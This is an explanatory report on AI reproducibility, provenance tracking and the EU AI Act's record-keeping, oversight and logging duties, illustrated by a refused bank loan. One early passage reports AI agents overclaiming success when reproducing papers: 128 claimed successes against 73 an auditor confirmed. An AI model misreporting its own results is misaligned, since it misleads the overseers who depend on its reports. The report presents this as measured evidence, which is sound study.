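Code sharing has improved, at least at top conferences. Kowald (2024), in *Trustworthy AI and its Connection to Reproducibility*, estimated that fewer than a third of AI papers shared their code. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used an AI classifier to check papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found that 77% of the 687 it could verify had released code. NeurIPS is one of the field's most selective conferences, so this figure doesn't describe AI research as a whole.

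Salunkhe and colleagues then gave four AI agents 100 of the papers, with one central result to reproduce from each. The best agent reproduced the result for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. Without the weights, the best rate was 27%, and without code it was 15%. Most failed attempts stopped well before using up their computing budget. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest agents available in late 2026 would probably do better.

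These rates are better evidence about the agents than about the papers. No human team attempted the same tasks, and each agent had one try at each paper, whereas Raff's longest successful effort spanned four and a half years. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range. The cause might be the agent, the hardware, the random seed or an error in the paper.

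The agents also judged their own work poorly. They claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI auditor that examined the logs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, although the strongest agent claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor.

A larger effort had similar trouble. Hugging Face and the research platform AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the papers of the 2026 ICML conference, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that they fully reproduced 266, while 23% of the papers had at least one claim that somebody falsified or contested. Agents have made checking cheap enough to try on a whole conference, at about $12 a run in Salunkhe's test. But independent teams got conflicting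 results for 242 papers, so somebody still has to check the reproductions.

### What an auditor gains

Reproducing an experiment and replaying one decision are different tasks. Suppose the bank that refused a loan in the earlier example uses a model that accepts applicants who score at least 600, and this applicant scored 599. Researchers retrain the model from the bank's data and get the same overall accuracy, but their version scores this applicant 601. In Gundersen's terms, the experiment may well be analysis reproducible, which is good enough for a scientific paper, but an auditor could not use the retrained model to find out why the bank refused the loan.

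To replay the decision, the auditor needs the saved model and records and the surrounding software, but not the training data. If the bank used a language model on a shared server, the replay may still give a different answer, because the server processed the original request in a batch with other users' requests. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the bank altered its records. The auditor could run the case many times and see how often the answer changes, which would at least show whether approval was nearly as likely as refusal.

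*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that rerunning the same code on the same data can repeat the same errors and biases. If the bank's model unfairly penalises a postcode, an exact rerun will do the same, so the auditor still has to test the model another way.

None of these reruns shows who is responsible for the refusal. Discussing medical AI, Albertoni and colleagues write that a team can reproduce an experiment without knowing who carried it out if the technical documentation is complete. They add that accountability may require the names of the people who did.

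## What records does the EU AI Act require, and do they answer TAILOR's questions?

The names of the people behind an AI system are part of what TAILOR's handbook calls traceability, which has two sides. Provenance tracking records how a dataset, model or output came about. Continuous performance monitoring follows a model after its release, and TAILOR wants it to catch outages and "drift", a gradual loss of performance as new data stop resembling the training data. For example, a credit model that learned who repays loans when interest rates were low may misjudge applicants after rates rise. Somebody has to compare its scores with later repayments to notice the errors.

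The EU's AI Act will require much of this by law for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, postponed the main duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

### How to record where a decision came from

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. It has three building blocks:

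- **Entities** are things, such as a dataset, a model file or a credit score.
- **Activities** use or produce entities. Training a model is an activity, and so is scoring an applicant.
- **Agents** are people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

Named relations connect them. An activity *used* one entity and *generated* another, and one agent may have *acted on behalf of* another. In the earlier example, a bank refused a loan because the applicant scored 599 and needed 600. The score is an entity. A scoring run on 3 March generated it, using the application form and version 4.2 of the model. That version came from a training run that used a file of past loans. A loan officer, acting on behalf of the bank, signed the refusal letter. An auditor can follow these links from the letter back to the past loans.

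PROV defines how to structure such records but doesn't specify what an AI company should put in them. Albertoni and colleagues found that researchers clearly disagree over how much information authors should document and in what detail. Two companies could therefore both use PROV and still produce records that an auditor can't compare.

Even a complete chain of links can omit the reasons behind a system's design, which may be what the applicant most wants to know. Kroll (2021) argued in *Outlining Traceability* that traceability must also connect a system's records to its purpose and to the decisions behind its design. The bank's log might show that the threshold was 600, but not that a manager chose 600 to reduce defaults and rejected 590. The applicant may mainly object to that choice. Some engineering definitions of traceability also refer to purpose. *From Traceability to Justifiability*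 (2026) quotes one that includes the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

The cause of a wrong credit score may also lie outside the bank. If a credit agency wrongly reported a missed payment, the model could have worked correctly and still produced the wrong score. *Decision Provenance* (2018) therefore proposes records of how data move between organisations, including what staff did with the data. It also warns that provenance won't solve every accountability problem.

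### The records behind a refused loan

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan among high-risk uses. The Act divides duties between the provider, here the firm that sold the model, and the deployer, here the bank. A bank that builds its own model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

An auditor would need at least six records to reconstruct the refusal:

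| Record | In the example | What the Act requires | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 | Documentation of the version, but no express duty to log which version scored this applicant | Provider |
| Training data | Past loans | A description of the data, their origin and their preparation | Provider |
| Input | The applicant's income and debts | Nothing specific to credit scoring, though the logs may contain it | Provider builds the logging; both keep the logs they control |
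| Output | 599 | The same as for the input | The same as for the input |
| Threshold | 600 | The reasoning behind it, if the provider chose it; nothing specific if the bank did | Provider |
| Human reviewer | The loan officer | A competent person to oversee the system, but no record of who reviewed this case | Bank |

The technical documentation provides the strongest entries. Article 11 requires the provider to write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists its contents. These include the key design choices and the reasons for them, which is close to what Kroll asked for. They also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the documentation supplies some names. Under the omnibus, small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, may provide this documentation in a simplified form.

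The logging duty is much vaguer. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation by the deployer, but the listed purposes don't include explaining why a particular person was refused.

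The Act gives a minimum list of records for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, but has no such list for credit scoring. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

A sensible provider would log more than the minimum. The compliance guide *Record keeping* suggests logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes by users, which would fill most of the gaps in the table. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for records of who changed which setting, on which model version and with whose approval. Those records would identify the manager who chose 600. But a provider that logs none of this could still argue that it complies with Article 12.

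The problem grows if an AI agent handles the application in many steps, for instance by reading bank statements, querying a credit agency and drafting the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) grades the records of such a system on four levels:

- **L0:** the documentation and logs that the Act requires, in as much detail as the provider chooses.
- **L1:** enough to recover the steps behind a decision and put them in order.
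- **L2:** enough to change one step and replay the rest with the same random choices.
- **L3:** enough to say what caused the decision, with the uncertainty stated, and to defend that answer against a hostile reader.

According to the paper, L0 isn't sufficient for any of the higher levels, although most monitoring software already delivers L1. The wording of Article 12 supports this verdict, though one would expect a harsh one from a proposal for stricter records. The legal minimum may therefore be lower than what many companies already record for their own engineers.

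Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, but another kind of lender could normally delete its logs after six months, perhaps before a refused applicant finds a lawyer.

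Article 18 also covers only documents about the model, so an auditor who arrives four years later may be able to read a careful description of version 4.2 but not run the model.

### Who checks the records?

For credit scoring, the provider does most of the compliance checking. Under Article 43, it examines its own documentation and quality management, then declares that the system complies. According to the omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, that outside bodies assess. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the assessment rules for those products.

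Under the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, independent auditors should be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights. The Act partly provides for this. National market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and datasets, and in limited cases its source code, and they can impose fines. This makes the Act far stronger than the voluntary checklist of 2020. But an authority usually examines a system after it is in use, and only if it decides to. Equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights now have to request documents made under the Act through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

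Deployers of systems that evaluate creditworthiness, such as the bank, must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before first using them, according to Smuha's note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can interpret the output, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. Under Article 26, the bank must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This resembles one condition for meaningful human control, that people should have authority only over tasks they can perform. But the Act does not require evidence that the oversight took place, so a loan officer who approved 200 refusals in an hour without reading them would leave the same legally required records as one who studied each case.

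Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime. This makes the handbook's continuous monitoring a legal requirement. The Commission was due to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. The definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A model that illegally marked down applicants of one ethnic origin could therefore cause a serious incident, while a single wrong score after a typing error probably would not count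 as one.

The applicant can use Article 86, which lets a person whom such a decision significantly affects ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. The bank might answer that the model gave the applicant a score of 599, mainly because of existing debts, and that the bank refuses anyone below 600. The applicant can then dispute the debts. But Article 86 gives no access to the logs or the technical documentation, so the applicant has to trust the bank's explanation or persuade an authority to investigate.

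### When the system runs on someone else's model

If the scoring software is built on a large language model, a third company is involved, the model's provider. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained and tested their models, and to tell the firms that build on them what the models can and can't do. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, Annex XI sets out what the documentation must contain, and Annex XII sets out what those firms must be told. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

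The supplier and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and under the omnibus they now face fines if they don't. None of this obliges the supplier to keep an old version running, so replaying the refusal may still be impossible.

### What applies in December 2026

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
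| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Documentation, logging and oversight for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

So the AI Act doesn't yet require the software firm or the bank to keep any of the records in the credit example. On paper, Articles 43, 72, 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, because they are outside the sections that the omnibus postponed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, and Article 111 exempts systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant whom a bank refuses today therefore probably can't rely on Article 86.

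Under that exemption, a bank that puts a scoring system into service in November 2027 could go on using it for years without the Act's logs, as long as the design stays much the same. The provider could also sell more copies of the same model under the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities, such as the benefits office in the earlier example, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act contained a similar exemption, but the omnibus made the cut-off for Annex III systems 16 months later.

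Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. Logging therefore has no finished standard, so providers have to work out for themselves what level of traceability is "appropriate".

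According to the omnibus, a delay was needed because missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. For example, a firm that designs its logging now might have to rebuild it once the standard is published.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that they only delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. Applicants could object instead that the delay weakens their protection. The omnibus states that it doesn't reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with 16 more months without the new duties. The missing standard is a good reason not to fine a firm for choosing the wrong log format, but a weaker reason not to require lenders to save the input, the score and the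 model version, which they can do without a standard.

### How the Act compares with TAILOR's questions

The Act and TAILOR share much of their vocabulary, but that doesn't show that TAILOR influenced the law. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the year before TAILOR presented its roadmap, and both drew on the work of the EU's expert group.

TAILOR wanted to know how to attribute harm to a person or group. The Act helps by naming the responsible organisations in advance, and Article 17 requires providers to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff. The Act also provides a forum with the power to punish, which the theory of meaningful human control left vague. But liability law still determines who pays the victim.

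Almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to self-driving cars, because motor vehicles belong to a group of products whose own laws the EU intends to update with similar requirements. The omnibus moved machinery, including the factory robot that injures a worker, into the same group. The omnibus also requires the Commission to add matching rules on documentation, logs, monitoring and incident reports to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

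The Act doesn't really answer TAILOR's question about reproducibility. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to get the same result again. A language model that scores an applicant 599 in one run and 601 in the next could still meet an accuracy target across thousands of applicants. The omnibus uses the word "reproducible", but in the ban on systems that generate intimate images, where it describes an abuse that users can repeat.

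The Act also doesn't cover most of the experiments that worried TAILOR's researchers. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions are reasonable, since a doctoral student shouldn't have to keep regulatory files for ten years to test an idea. But if a credit model begins as a research project, a company has to document its training data and design choices before selling it. A laboratory that kept no records will have to reconstruct them, and may be unable to reproduce its own model.
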